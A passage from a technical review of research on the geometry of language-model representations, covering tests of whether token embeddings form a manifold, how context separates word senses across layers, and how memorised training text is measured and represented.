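On a gently curved manifold, the slope should stay the same as the radius grows, as long as the radius is below the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally close to every point on it. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or if two parts of it pass close together. If the slope changes by a statistically significant amount at a radius below the reach, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

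The second hypothesis is weaker and allows the set to have more dimensions up close than from a distance. Consider a long strip of width 2. A circle of radius 0.5 centred on the middle of the strip covers an area of 0.79, and a circle of radius 1 covers 3.14, four times as much. But a circle of radius 10 covers about 40 and one of radius 20 about 80, only twice as much, because the strip extends in only one direction. The slope has therefore fallen from 2 to 1. Data could look like this if meaningful variation ran along the strip and noise ran across it. Mathematicians call the general structure a fiber bundle, and Robinson and colleagues prove that on a smooth one the slope can only fall as the radius increases.

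A significant increase in slope therefore rejects both hypotheses. Such an increase could occur at a token on a thin thread that widens into a strip, because a small ball around the token contains only thread and a larger one also contains part of the strip. The researchers test for an increase twice, once at smaller radii and once at larger ones.

### The curve for the dollar sign

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the method with three GPT-2 tokens. The curve for "#" has a slope of about 53, with no significant change. At that slope, increasing the radius from 3.8 to 4.0 multiplies the number of tokens inside by about 15.

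The curve for "$" bends twice. Its slope falls at a radius of about 3.8, which is incompatible with a manifold but not with a fiber bundle, then rises at about 4.0, which is incompatible with both. The curve for "¢" bends once, at about 3.9, and violates only the manifold hypothesis.

None of these slope changes is significant in the main results, which use a significance level of 0.001. A token fails the test at that level only if its p-value, the probability under the hypothesis of a slope change at least as large as the observed one, is below 0.001. Passing the test does not prove the hypothesis, so "#" may or may not have a smooth neighbourhood.

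### Results for four models

The researchers tested every token in GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral-7B, and Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics. The table gives the number of tokens at which each hypothesis failed.

| Model | Tokens tested | Manifold | Fiber bundle, smaller radii | Fiber bundle, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
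| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

In each model, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for between 0.10% and 0.14% of tokens. These are the irregular tokens. A single genuine rejection is enough to show that the whole set of token embeddings isn't a gently curved manifold.

At a threshold of 0.001, testing each token separately would produce about 50 false rejections in GPT-2, 50 in Pythia, and 32 in each of the other two models, even if every neighbourhood were smooth. The actual counts are 68, 54, 33 and 40. Robinson and colleagues note that their p-values account for multiple testing. If the correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance would produce almost no rejections, so the counts are strong evidence that some neighbourhoods are not smooth. If it covers only the tests made at each token, most of the listed tokens could be false alarms.

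A few would remain in either case. The Bonferroni correction, a strict standard method, divides the significance threshold by the number of tokens tested. Applied to the listed p-values with a 5% chance of any false rejection per model, it leaves seven irregular tokens: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, three in Llemma including "clojure", "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia. Every model would still fail the manifold test, if p-values this extreme are accurate. The fiber-bundle hypothesis would fail only in GPT-2, at "Xan".

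Robinson and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on individual tokens. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at smaller radii a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more. The distribution of estimates has at least three peaks, which the conference poster for *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* associates with different kinds of token. One group contains numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, another contains single English words, and the third is mostly word fragments. Estimates from a limited number of neighbours are noisy, but noise alone wouldn't obviously sort tokens by kind.

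### Would ambiguous words create singularities?

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, had already argued that the space of word vectors can't be a manifold near an ambiguous word. They studied static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. A good vector for "mole" would be close to the vectors for "birthmark" and "counterspy", but those two should be far apart.

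Jakubowski and colleagues start from an imagined space of meanings in which every meaning has its own point. Even if that space is a perfect manifold, using one word for several meanings joins their points together. They call the result a pinched manifold. If the meanings lie on a surface, the neighbourhood of "mole" looks like several discs joined at their centres. This differs from a single flat disc because removing the joined point leaves a separate piece for each meaning, whereas removing the centre of a disc leaves a connected ring.

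This suggests a way to detect ambiguity from the vectors alone. Jakubowski and colleagues take a word's nearest neighbours, record the direction from the word to each, and treat the directions as points on a sphere. They grow a ball around every point and note the radius at which each pair of clusters merges. The word's topological polysemy is the sum of these radii, up to a constant factor. They report that this measure correlates well with the number of meanings a word has.

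However, the measure depends on distances as well as the number of clusters. The merging radii are half the lengths of the links in the shortest network that connects all the points, so the score is proportional to the network's total length. If a word has 50 neighbours in two very tight groups in opposite directions, the network needs one link of length 2 and 48 tiny ones, which add up to just over 2. If the 50 directions are all perpendicular, it needs 49 links of length 1.41, which add up to 69. A word with neighbours scattered in every direction would therefore score far higher than a word with two sharply separated meanings. The correlation might come from scatter rather than pinching, especially since common words tend to have more meanings and may also have more varied neighbours.

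Jakubowski and colleagues' other evidence comes from a 2010 competition in which programs had to group 8,915 uses of 100 ambiguous nouns and verbs by meaning, without a list of the meanings. A simple method that used the same topological idea, but not the polysemy score, performed almost as well as that year's best entry. This suggests that a word's neighbours contain information about its meanings, but a method can use that information even if the space has no literal pinch point.

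### The tokens that fail

Robinson and colleagues adopt polysemy as one possible explanation for their irregular tokens. Their examples are "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs, and "aunder", a fragment of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money.

But many of the other tokens have no obvious ambiguity. The GPT-2 tokens that fail the fiber-bundle test also include "laughable", "nuance", "Thankfully", "Malaysian" and "donor". The paper describes GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only begin a word, but its list marks only about two-thirds of the 68 that way. GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, so this label mostly reflects how the tokenizer divides text. The paper describes Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all fragments and short meaningless strings, but the list includes "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman".

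It's easy to find a second use for a common English word after it has failed a test, and easier still for a fragment that can be completed in several ways. A fair comparison would count the dictionary meanings of both the irregular tokens and other tokens of similar frequency. Robinson and colleagues also support the polysemy explanation by saying that fiber-bundle failures are more frequent at larger radii, but their totals across the four models are 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

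Llemma and Mistral allow a better comparison because they have identical vocabularies. If ambiguity in the language caused the failures, the two models' lists of failing tokens should overlap, but no readable word or fragment appears in both. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which could give the same word different neighbours, but random false alarms would also produce two lists with almost nothing in common.

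Another problem with looking for ambiguous words on these lists is that the neighbour-counting test can miss the kind of pinch that Jakubowski and colleagues describe. Suppose two flat sheets meet at a single point at right angles, which is possible in four dimensions. A ball of radius $r$ around that point contains an area of $\pi r^2$ from each sheet, or $2\pi r^2$ in total. The pinch therefore doubles the number of neighbours, but the log-log slope is still 2 at every radius, as it would be for a single sheet.

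Now centre the ball on a different point, a distance $s$ from the pinch along one sheet. Until the radius reaches $s$, the ball contains only that sheet and the slope is 2. Beyond $s$ it also takes in part of the other sheet, and the total area is

$$\pi r^2+\pi(r^2-s^2)=\pi(2r^2-s^2) .$$

The slope jumps to 4 at $r=s$ and then falls back towards 2. If "mole" were a pinch of this kind, it would pass the test, while nearby words such as "birthmark" could fail it. "Mole" would fail if its meanings lay in regions of different dimension, because a sheet joined to a solid gives a slope that rises from 2 towards 3. The number of ambiguous words that fail the test is therefore weak evidence for or against the pinched-manifold account.

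### Context and singular inputs

Robinson and colleagues argue that surrounding words don't reliably resolve an irregularity at one token. They consider the set of all sequences of $w$ tokens, with each token embedded separately. Their argument uses the lemma that if $X$ and the product $X\times Y$ (the set of all pairs with one member from each) are both manifolds, then $Y$ is too. If the token set isn't a manifold but the set of sequences of length $w-1$ is, then the set of sequences of length $w$ can't be. At best, every other length gives a manifold.

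The paper states the lemma for any topological space $Y$, but it is false in that generality. R. H. Bing's dogbone space, constructed in the 1950s, is a counterexample because it isn't a manifold, although its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The proof treats the projection from $X\times Y$ to $Y$ as a surjective submersion, a type of smooth map. That presupposes a smooth structure on $Y$, which the proof needs to establish.

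The lemma does hold for smooth submanifolds of ordinary space, which is the case that matters for token embeddings. If $X$ and $X\times Y$ are both smooth submanifolds, we can project $X\times Y$ onto $X$ instead. This projection is a submersion because, at any pair $(x,y)$, we can move in every direction of $X$ while keeping $y$ fixed. By a standard theorem, the pairs with a fixed $x$ then form a smooth submanifold, which is a copy of $Y$. The argument about longer inputs still works with this restriction, but it concerns the raw inputs before attention has combined any of them.

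### When irregularities reach the output

Another theorem in the paper connects those inputs to what the model produces. Suppose that the token set lies inside a smooth manifold of dimension $d$, each embedding has $\ell$ entries, the model reads $w$ tokens, and we collect $m$ output tokens. The theorem requires

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell}<m\le w .$$

Under this condition, a generic transformer topologically embeds the set of inputs into the output. The map is one-to-one and continuous, and its inverse is also continuous, so a pinch in the input set reappears in the output set. "Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all the transformers considered, but any particular trained model could be one.

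A suitable $m$ can exist only if $2d<\ell$. Robinson and colleagues set $d$ to the median of their dimension estimates, separately for smaller and larger radii. The last two columns of the table give the smallest number of output tokens that satisfies the first inequality. This number must not exceed $w$.

| Model | $\ell$ | $w$ | $d$, smaller radii | $d$, larger radii | Smallest $m$, smaller radii | Smallest $m$, larger radii |
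|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 14 | 1,038 | 38 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 11 | 8,193 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 6 | 97 | 13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 5 | 217 | 11 |

Mistral and Pythia meet the condition with either estimate. GPT-2 and Llemma meet it only with the larger-radius estimate. GPT-2 narrowly misses it with the smaller-radius estimate of 389, because twice 389 is 778.

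The larger-radius estimates are hard to justify because they describe the set as it looks from a distance, where the strip seems one-dimensional, but the manifold in the theorem has to contain all the fine detail. The median estimate is also too low for the manifold's dimension, because the manifold must include the tokens with high-dimensional neighbourhoods. A quarter of Mistral's smaller-radius estimates are 220 or more, and a quarter of Pythia's are 235 or more. Both figures are well below the limit of 2,048, but even a few tokens above that limit would violate the condition.

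When the theorem applies, it implies that the shape of one set carries over to another. It doesn't imply that a model's responses are unstable, because a topological embedding is continuous, so inputs that are close enough together give outputs that are close together. Robinson and colleagues go further and predict that, of two prompts with the same meaning, the one with an irregular token will tend to get a less stable response. That would require the map to be steep near the token, which is a different property from having a pinched or sharply curved set of inputs.

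They also expect repeated runs of the same prompt to vary more if the prompt contains an irregular token. But the model gets the same vectors on each run, and the variation comes from random sampling of the next token. An irregular token could increase this variation only if the model spread its next-token probabilities more widely after that token, and the theorem doesn't imply that it does.

According to the conference poster, neither longer contexts nor fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) resolves the instabilities, which might also explain glitch tokens (tokens that cause erratic output). Fine-tuning would leave the embedding table's irregularities in place if it didn't change the table, but otherwise it could move or remove them.

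Robinson and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how irregular tokens affect the variability of a model's responses. One such experiment could use pairs of prompts that are identical except for one word, where the two words are near-synonyms and only one is an irregular token. It would make the same small edit to both prompts and compare how much the next-token probabilities change. The two words would need similar frequencies, since a model could handle a rare word badly for reasons unrelated to the geometry around it.

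### Isolated points and uneven density

The tests treat the vocabulary as a sample from a continuous set. Because the vocabulary is a finite set of isolated points, the tests can rule out a manifold only by limiting how sharply it may bend.

Robinson and colleagues set this limit by estimating the reach from plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than they assumed, a slope change could come from a smooth but sharply curved manifold. They acknowledge that a rejection can't distinguish such a manifold from a true singularity, such as a cusp or a pinch point. In a three-dimensional projection of Mistral's embeddings, "ember" looks like a cusp and "ly" like a pinch, but a projection can create sharp points and crossings that are absent from the original set.

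Uneven density is another possible explanation. Suppose tokens lie along a straight line and are ten times as dense beyond a distance of 1 from the chosen token as they are within it. Increasing the radius from 1 to 1.1 then doubles the number of neighbours, which gives a slope of about 7 even though the set is one-dimensional. If the density changes smoothly, this effect disappears at small enough radii, and the theorem behind the tests concerns that small-radius limit. With a fixed vocabulary, there may be no neighbours left at radii that small.

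A natural replacement for the manifold would be a stratified space, which consists of smooth pieces of different dimensions joined together. Examples include a sheet with a thread attached and a pinched manifold, where the glued points are zero-dimensional pieces. The varying dimensions in the four models would fit such a structure, but the tests can only reject smoothness, so showing that the space is stratified would need separate evidence.

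All of these results concern the vectors at the start of the model, before context has any effect. Jakubowski and colleagues expected ambiguity to affect the shape of contextual embeddings less. Robinson and colleagues' method could in principle test this, because it works on any cloud of points. Contextual embeddings could also supply more points to test, because running the model on more text produces more of them, whereas the vocabulary is fixed.

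## Studies of how context selects a word's sense

"Bank" has the same embedding in every text, so any difference between its senses must come from the layers. Mabrok suggests that a word's vector moves rapidly between distant regions when context determines its meaning. Several studies have measured how far apart those regions are, but few have examined the path between them.

### How a word's vector picks up its context

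The embedding of "lamb" is the same whether the word means the animal or the meat. In "She liked the marinated lamb", attention heads then add information from "marinated". In "She liked the friendly lamb", they add information from "friendly" instead, which leads to a different vector.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked in Pythia models for heads that attend to the word that disambiguates a noun. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head gave this word an average of 76% of its attention. The word always came immediately before the noun, so the head might just have been attending to the previous token. They therefore separated the two words, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", and tried verbs as cues. The small model's heads often failed these tests, but several heads in a model with 410 million parameters kept attending to the cue. Disabling the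 selected heads made both models worse at separating senses, especially the small one.

Selecting a sense doesn't require an attention switch. "Marinated" and "friendly" occupy the same position in the two sentences, so a head can attend to that position in both and copy different information from it.

Attention to the cue is also a poor measure of how well a model separates senses. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared 24 BERT-style models in English and Spanish. After they accounted for several other factors, more attention to the cue was associated with slightly worse agreement with human judgements. They suggest that better models may spread disambiguation over more heads, or that the strongest head's attention is the wrong measure.

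### Cues that come after the word

"The match burned my fingers" and "The match ended without a winner" use unrelated meanings of "match". A left-to-right model computes the vector at "match" from the words "The match" alone, so the vector is the same in both sentences at every layer. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, tried GPT-2 and found that all their sentences beginning with "The" and the ambiguous word gave identical vectors for that word, so they dropped the model from the study.

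GPT-2 can still use later words to determine the sense of "match". At "burned", a head can attend to "match" and combine information from both words, and later positions can use the result. The word's sense is then resolved from "burned" onward, and the vector at "match" doesn't change. In BERT, every position can attend to the whole sentence, so "burned" can change the vector at "match".

This difference limits which sentences researchers can use. Rivière and Trott kept only 504 of the 672 sentence pairs in their English dataset, because the cues for its ambiguous verbs came after the verbs and Pythia cannot attend to later words. In Trott and Rivière's Spanish sentences, the cue always followed the noun, so they tested only models that attend in both directions.

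### BERT's vectors and human judgements

Early studies of contextual word senses mostly used BERT. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, asked 105 students to arrange the senses of words on a screen, with related senses close together. Each student saw 14 of the study's 32 words. For each sense, Nair and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors over labelled uses of the word, then measured the cosine distance between these averages. This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones.

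The rank correlation between BERT's distances and the students' was 0.565, compared with 0.062 for random arrangements. Homonyms such as the two kinds of "bat" were further apart than related senses such as "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat. Because BERT's distances are between averages, they don't show whether the individual uses form two tight groups or fill the space between the averages.

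Haber and Poesio wrote short sentences for 28 nouns, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" (the organisation) and "The newspaper got wet from the rain" (the object). People rated how similar the noun's meaning was in pairs of these sentences, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.89 for the same sense, 0.73 for related senses and 0.17 for unrelated meanings.

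BERT Large gave the same ordering, but with smaller differences. Its average cosine similarity was 0.84 for related senses and 0.64 for unrelated meanings, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.69. These figures use the sum of the last four layers. With the last layer alone, the averages were 0.72 and 0.44, so the apparent separation depends on the choice of layers.

The vectors also reflect the surrounding sentence, whatever the word's sense. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, built more than 3,000 comparisons in Galician, Portuguese, Spanish and English. One set used the sentence "We're going to the airport by coach" and replaced "coach" with "bus" or "bicycle". The best models could separate homonyms in different contexts, but they gave words with different meanings very similar vectors when the sentences were similar. Two clusters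 of vectors for "bank" might therefore partly reflect the difference between texts about banking and texts about rivers, which would also separate the vectors of many other words.

### Layer by layer in newer models

In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) controlled for some of this by comparing uses with the same meaning as well as uses with different meanings. They tested 21 models on sentences written by language models, ten for each of a homonym's two meanings. Their score is the average angle between uses with different meanings minus the average angle between uses with the same meaning, corrected for the angles between random words in the same sentences. A score of zero means that different meanings are no further apart than two uses of one meaning.

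In English, the layer with the best score varied widely between models:

| Model | Best score (degrees) | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 25.3 | 12 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | 6 | 19% |
| GPT-2 XL | 15.8 | 48 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.1 | 8 | 29% |

DeBERTa separated the meanings better than Llama, even though it has 434 million parameters and Llama has eight billion. DeBERTa attends in both directions, so it can use cues that come after the homonym, which Llama can't do at that position. This may explain part of DeBERTa's advantage.

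Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed individual pairs of sentences through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The cosine distance between a homonym's vectors in the two sentences rose in the middle layers and then fell. In GPT-2, it averaged 0.07 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.17 in late layers. In Qwen, the medians were 0.38, 0.63 and 0.42. But the next-token predictions read from each layer kept diverging as the distance fell.

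This combination is possible because cosine distance is small when two vectors share a large component. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine distance of only 0.02, but if the final matrix computes a token's score as 5 times the second entry, the score is 5 for the first vector and $-5$ for the second. A small distance between late-layer vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped distinguishing the meanings.

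However, some of the sentences can't be used to measure disambiguation at the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the models have processed neither "river" nor "deposit" when they reach "bank", so any difference between the vectors there comes from "The" and "I need to go to the". Other pairs are suitable, such as one that puts "wireless" before "mouse".

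As a control, Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for reordered sentences and 0.55 for homonyms. Word order alone therefore can't explain the larger distance for homonyms, but the homonym sentences also differed in their other words. A stronger control would use the same meaning of "bank" in two unrelated sentences, as Ma and colleagues did.

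Scott and colleagues also swapped the two sentences' vectors at the ambiguous word and ran the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions shared about a third of their ten most likely tokens with the other sentence's predictions when the swap was in an early layer, and about 97% when it was in a late layer. They interpret this as evidence that late-layer vectors carry the distinction between senses. But if the predictions come from the same position as the swapped vector, a late swap replaces almost everything that determines them, so we should expect the same result for any two vectors, including those for two uses of "bank" with the same meaning.

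These studies show that the separation between a word's senses builds up over several layers. Nearly every comparison uses two sentences in which the word already has different meanings, so the studies don't measure how quickly the word's vector would move if the context changed gradually.

### Discrete senses or continuous meaning

Many psychologists think that a word's meaning varies continuously with context, and that dictionaries impose artificial boundaries on this variation by dividing words into senses. Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) describe this view in *Shades of meaning* and note that lexicographers can spend months dividing a word like "run" into senses. In their simulations, BERT's vectors distinguished unambiguous words, homonyms and polysemous words in ways that matched existing classifications.

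The best evidence for discrete meanings comes from homonyms. People in Haber and Poesio's study rated a homonym's meanings as almost entirely different, and they disliked sentences that used two of them at once, rating their acceptability at 0.41 on average. Nair and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a word's dictionary sense from its BERT vector. The classifiers scored an average of 0.76 out of 1, while guessing at random or always choosing the most common sense scored below 0.5. This result is weaker evidence for discrete meanings, because a classifier can also divide a continuum, such as temperature into "warm" and "cold".

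Supporters of continuous meaning can cite acceptability ratings for polysemous words. People rated sentences that combined two related senses at 0.64 on average, so one use of "newspaper" can often refer to both an organisation and an object. Ratings also varied considerably between pairs of related senses, whereas we would expect them to be more uniform if all senses were equally separate.

Rivière and Trott provide similar evidence from newer models. They used cosine distances to predict people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how related two uses of a word were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the smallest Pythia model and 60% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, close to the human benchmark of 64%. But graded distances between senses don't prove that any uses lie between them, because completely separate senses can also be at different distances from each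 other.

In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) argues that transformers combine features of both views. The embedding table stores one fixed vector for a word, like a core meaning, and the layers turn it into a different vector for each context. Homonyms may fit the discrete view better than polysemous words do. Neither view implies that a word's vector changes abruptly, because it can move continuously between two discrete meanings.

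### Why separate clusters don't prove a jump

Suppose that "bank" has its financial meaning 20 times as often as its riverside meaning. The log-odds of the riverside meaning, which are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, are then about $-3$. Now suppose that each cue word, such as "muddy" or "fishing", is about 4.5 times as likely to appear with the riverside meaning. If the cues are independent, each one adds 1.5 to the log-odds. The probability of the riverside meaning is

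$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}} ,$$

where $L$ is the log-odds. Let the vector for "bank" be a mixture of a riverside vector $v_r$ and a financial vector $v_f$, weighted by these probabilities:

$$v=p\,v_r+(1-p)\,v_f .$$

| Cue words | Log-odds | Probability of riverside | Share of the distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 14% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 32% |
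| 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 14% |

The second and third cues move the vector more than twice as far as the first and fourth, although all four are equally strong. This transition is steep but continuous, like an attention switch between two tokens.

The same formula can produce two clusters, because writers usually give enough context to make the intended meaning clear. Suppose that, of 1,000 uses of "bank", 480 have log-odds of $-3$ or less, 480 have log-odds of 3 or more, and 40 fall in between. Then 96% of the vectors lie within 5% of one end of the line. A plot would show two dense groups with a few scattered points between them, and a sample of 50 uses would contain about two of those points.

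A real transformer may not mix two fixed vectors this way, and its MLP blocks could make the transition steeper, as they did in the interpolation experiments. But the example shows that clusters can come from the distribution of contexts, even when the map from context to vector is smooth.

Mabrok's own maps show a similar pattern for next-token predictions. The points form a diffuse cloud at the first layer and separate clusters at the last. Positions where the model strongly prefers one next token lie inside the clusters, and those where two tokens nearly tie lie along the boundaries. These boundary points show that the model does produce intermediate vectors. One of the two mapping methods, UMAP, mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the width of a gap on that map also doesn't reliably indicate distance in the original space.

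### Is sense resolution a fold or a cusp?

In physics, a fold often means a point where a system loses a stable state and has to jump to another. Take a quantity $x$ that changes at the rate $c+x-x^3$, where $c$ is an outside force. It comes to rest where

$$x^3-x=c .$$

If $c$ rises slowly from $-1$, $x$ stays negative until $c$ reaches about 0.385. The negative resting state then disappears, and $x$ jumps from about $-0.58$ to 1.15. If $c$ now falls, $x$ stays positive until $c$ reaches about $-0.385$, then jumps back. At $c=0$, $x$ can therefore be either $-1$ or 1, depending on its history, an effect called hysteresis.

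A transformer can't behave like this in a single pass, because it computes its vector from the current input alone. If we add evidence for the riverside meaning in small steps and then remove it in the same steps, the model gives the same vectors in reverse order. Putting "loan" before "river" can give a different result from putting it after, but only because the two orders are different inputs. A conversation can also depend on its history, since the model's earlier replies become part of its input.

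Some psychological models of ambiguity have several stable states. Cevoli and colleagues describe a network that starts with a blend of a word's meanings and updates itself repeatedly until it settles on one. Such a network could show hysteresis if it started each new word from its previous state instead of a fresh blend. Mabrok's description would suit such a network better than a transformer.

In geometry, a fold can mean that a smooth map sends two inputs to one output, as $x\mapsto x^2$ does with 2 and $-2$. For "bank", two contexts would give exactly the same vector. The theorem from Nikolaou and colleagues almost surely rules this out for different prompts ending in "bank", but not for artificial blends of embeddings.

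A cusp would also need separate evidence. In the log-odds example, the vector travels along a straight line, and changing its speed doesn't bend the line. In a smooth model such as GPT-2, a path can form a cusp only where its speed falls to zero, as at $t=0$ on the curve $(t^2,t^3)$, so a cusp can't occur there at the fastest part of a transition between two meanings. A model with ReLU can also produce a corner while the vector is moving.

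### Measuring the transition

A direct test would use contexts that shift gradually from one meaning to the other. Researchers could ask people which meaning of "bank" they expect after reading various openings, then select openings for which between 5% and 95% expect the riverside meaning. For a left-to-right model, every cue would have to come before "bank". The openings should all have the same number of tokens and the same grammar, since differences in either can change the vector.

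The researchers would then record the vector at "bank" in every layer and measure how far along the line from the average financial use to the average riverside use it lies, and how far it is from that line. Plotting both distances against people's expectations would show where the vector moves fastest and whether the change is sharper in later layers. Repeating the test with "shore" or "office" in place of "bank" would show how much of the movement comes from the sentence's topic.

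To look for a true jump, researchers would have to blend the embeddings of two cue words, such as "river" and "savings", and keep halving the steps. They could also check for a cusp by comparing the directions of successive movements. As the steps shrink, these directions become more alike on a smooth path with nonzero speed but stay nearly opposite at a cusp. Marro and colleagues blended words in this way, but they changed the fruit in the question instead of the context around an ambiguous word, and they measured the answers instead of the internal vectors.

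Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, come closer to this experiment. They gave a sentence one word at a time to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. After each added word, they recomputed an earlier token's vector and measured how far it had moved.

Storer and Zimmerman used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. A standard example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", where "raced" seems to be the main verb until the reader reaches "fell". They found that the vectors' movement was disrupted around the words that force a new interpretation, and then recovered. A classifier given the sequence of movements could distinguish these sentences from matched unambiguous ones almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when they shuffled the order of the movements.

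This is evidence that an interpretation can change noticeably within a sentence, and that the change affects the vectors of earlier words. But each step adds a whole word, so the disruption could be a smooth response to a strong cue. The study also uses only the vectors from RoBERTa's last layer, which leaves open whether the change builds up gradually through the network or happens mostly in a few layers.

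## Studies of whether memorised text is represented apart

Mabrok also claims that memorised training examples may lie off the manifold, in isolated clusters or spikes. Many studies measure how much text language models memorise, but few examine where models represent that text relative to other text.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a text extractable if a model reproduces it exactly when given the tokens that precede it in the training data. They gave GPT-Neo models all but the last 50 tokens of each passage from a sample of the Pile and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50.

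The version with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different collection of text, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A model can predict such text without having seen it. The sample deliberately included many passages with multiple copies in the Pile, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much of the whole training set the model had memorised.

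Extraction also depends on the length of the prompt. The largest GPT-Neo model, with six billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A model may therefore need a long stretch of a passage before it can complete the rest, and its vectors near the start of the passage may show no sign of memorisation.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides extractable text into three categories, using prompts and continuations of 32 tokens each. Recitation covers sequences with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences, religious texts and standard web-page code. Reconstruction covers text that a model could complete without storing it, because it repeats a short phrase or counts upwards. Recollection covers all other extractable text.

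Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every Pythia model studied. Recollection's share grew from 4.5% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Simple rules sort the text into these categories, and some text classed as recollection looks misplaced, including legal and religious passages that may be slight variations on common ones, and code that follows more complicated templates than the rules detect.

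Requiring an exact match can make memorisation look more all-or-nothing than it is. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, reproduces a 50-token passage exactly in 61% of cases. At 95% per token, this falls to 8%.

### What isolated clusters would look like

If memorised passages form isolated clusters, the vector at the end of a memorised prefix should be unusually far from the vectors for other texts. Its few close neighbours should come from copies or near-copies of the same passage. Suppose the vectors for 20 versions of a licence lie within a distance of 1 from each other, and all other vectors are at least 10 away. A ball around one version then contains the same 20 points at every radius between 1 and 10, so a dimension estimate based on how the neighbour count grows over that range is zero. A spike would still connect to the rest of the set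 but bend very sharply.

People also expect memorised text to be fragile, meaning that a slight change to the prefix destroys the continuation. This has to be tested separately from the distances between representations. An isolated vector could sit in the middle of a large region where every nearby vector gives the same continuation, and a memorised passage could be fragile even in a crowded part of the space.

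### Toy models that store single examples

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, provide the clearest case of a network storing individual examples. Their toy model receives 10,000 numbers, nearly all zero, compresses them to a short vector $h=Wx$, and tries to reconstruct the input as

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b) .$$

In the main experiments $h$ had only two entries, so the researchers could plot it. With a small training set, the vectors for the training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. With a large training set, the model gave five of the 10,000 input features separate directions, which formed a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest.

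To track this change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each training example has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2} ,$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ rescaled to length 1. An example whose vector is perpendicular to all the others scores 1. Five examples spaced evenly around a circle score 0.4 each, and 100 examples score 0.02 each.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main results and also repeated an example within a large training set. Two or three copies made no qualitative difference, but with more copies the model learned a mixture of individual examples and general features. In one model trained on 30,000 examples, an item that appeared five times got its own direction, replacing one of five general features. This resembles recitation, in which a language model memorises the passages it sees most often.

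Memorised examples can each have a separate direction and still not be isolated from one another. With 500 examples around a circle, neighbouring directions are only 0.72 degrees apart, and all 500 points lie on a smooth curve. The map from $x$ to $h$ is also linear, so $h$ can't jump when $x$ changes gradually. Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real models.

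### Loss curvature and activations

Loss curvature describes how quickly a model's prediction error, or loss, rises as its weights change. It is unrelated to the manifold curvature that Mabrok measured. Earlier work found that the loss on a memorised example rises steeply when the weights move in certain directions.

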